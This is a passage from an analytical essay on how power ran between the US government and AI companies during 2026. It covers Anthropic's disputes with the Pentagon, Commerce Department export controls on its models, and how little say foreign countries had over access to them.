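The suit was less than three weeks old when the companies issued their cryptography statement, so its outcome can't yet count as evidence. But structural power did not stop California from suing, even though the state has more reason than most places to avoid frightening AI companies away. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there, and their employees pay state taxes.

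### Who got their way

The disputes can be read as evidence of the state's strength. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order within hours, although it thought the order was a mistake. It didn't threaten to withdraw its other models or to stop working with the government. When the Pentagon lost in court in San Francisco and Anthropic lost in Washington, each side responded with further legal arguments.

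Anthropic also maintained its refusal. Almost nine months after Hegseth's deadline, Michael was still complaining on television about the company's terms. The Pentagon had carried out its threat without getting what it wanted, which Bachrach and Baratz would count as a failure of power. Anthropic could not make the Pentagon buy Claude on its terms either, and the two lost each other's business.

The government and AI companies influenced each other. The government took a leading product off the market with a letter and changed OpenAI's release plans with a request. AI companies led officials to stretch export law to cover AI models and to write new procedures for using Mythos. These effects are hard to compare, but the government's were faster and harder to resist. On this evidence, AI companies don't have even primacy over the federal government on national security.

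Some events also suggest that the companies were in a strong position. The export controls lasted 18 days. Agencies kept asking for models from a company that the president had told them to drop. Most importantly, the government relied on companies to tell it what the dangers were. Officials reportedly heard about the Fable jailbreak from one company and studied it with another's help, and the National Security Agency learned of the weaknesses in cryptography from the developers. When the Pentagon did its own analysis, it misunderstood how Claude works on Pentagon computers.

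This dependence on companies for knowledge is a weakness. An official who can stop any model, but can't tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one, may stop the wrong models or approve whatever the developer recommends. Still, regulators also work with manufacturers before lifting restrictions on drugs and aircraft, and that alone doesn't show that the manufacturers are in control. It would help to know what Anthropic promised in June and whether Commerce's own experts were satisfied. If those experts had objected and other officials had overruled them because agencies needed Mythos, the case that the companies are in control would be much stronger.

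All this evidence comes from one country in less than a year, and Anthropic was the target in both of the disputes that had produced results by December. Anthropic is also unusual, since by Hegseth's account other suppliers had never raised its concerns. When a developer quietly agrees to what the Pentagon wants, or a ministry to what a developer wants, there is no lawsuit to study.

### Whether the state could dominate through the companies

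The disputes also fit a different worry, that the government could gain dominance by commanding the companies. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, won in court and obtained Claude without restrictions, he could have used it for the surveillance that Anthropic had refused to support. Nobody at Anthropic would have known, because the company can't see how the military uses its models. The concentration of AI capability in a few firms would have helped him, because a government has to compel only a handful of suppliers.

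Milder forms of control already exist. The Commerce Department approved Fable before it returned, and in late June officials had a say in which organisations could use the strongest models first. Early access is very valuable to a bank or a software company. If officials gave it to their political allies, they would be converting political power into commercial success, the kind of conversion Walzer wanted societies to block. There is no sign that they did so in June. Anthropic described the organisations on its list as ones that run and defend critical infrastructure.

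Several things limited the government in 2026. A court struck down the boycott, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their companies stood to gain from its exclusion. A group of 149 former judges also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

But if the Washington ruling stands, future administrations will have a tool that is much easier to use. Companies that sell to the government will know that their contract terms can get them labelled a security risk, even if their motives are innocent. Most would probably drop such terms before anyone threatened them. So far, there is more evidence of a state trying to command AI companies than of the reverse.

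### Countries without a say

People outside the United States had the least influence over these disputes. Lutnick's order targeted them, and American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. Chow (2026), reporting from Hong Kong, described the order the same way in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. When access to Mythos began to return on 26 June, US organisations got it first.

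Britain's AI Security Institute had helped a US company test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British officials had no part in the decision to withdraw the model from British users. Anthropic could challenge the US government in court. A hospital in Leeds or a bank in Seoul would have had much more difficulty doing so, because foreigners abroad generally can't claim US constitutional rights.

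The US government had dominance over these countries in one decision, whether their citizens could use two models. The harm was probably small, because older Claude models and competing products were still available and the controls didn't last long. A country whose courts and ministries all ran on one American model would be harmed much more. Its supplier might have to stop serving it even if the supplier wanted to continue. Singapore's government, for example, has signed an agreement with Anthropic on adopting AI, but that agreement can't bind the Commerce Department.

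A second American supplier would give such a country little protection, because the same department could send that supplier the same letter. An open-weight model running on the country's own computers would be safer because the US government could not switch it off, though it might be several months behind the best models.
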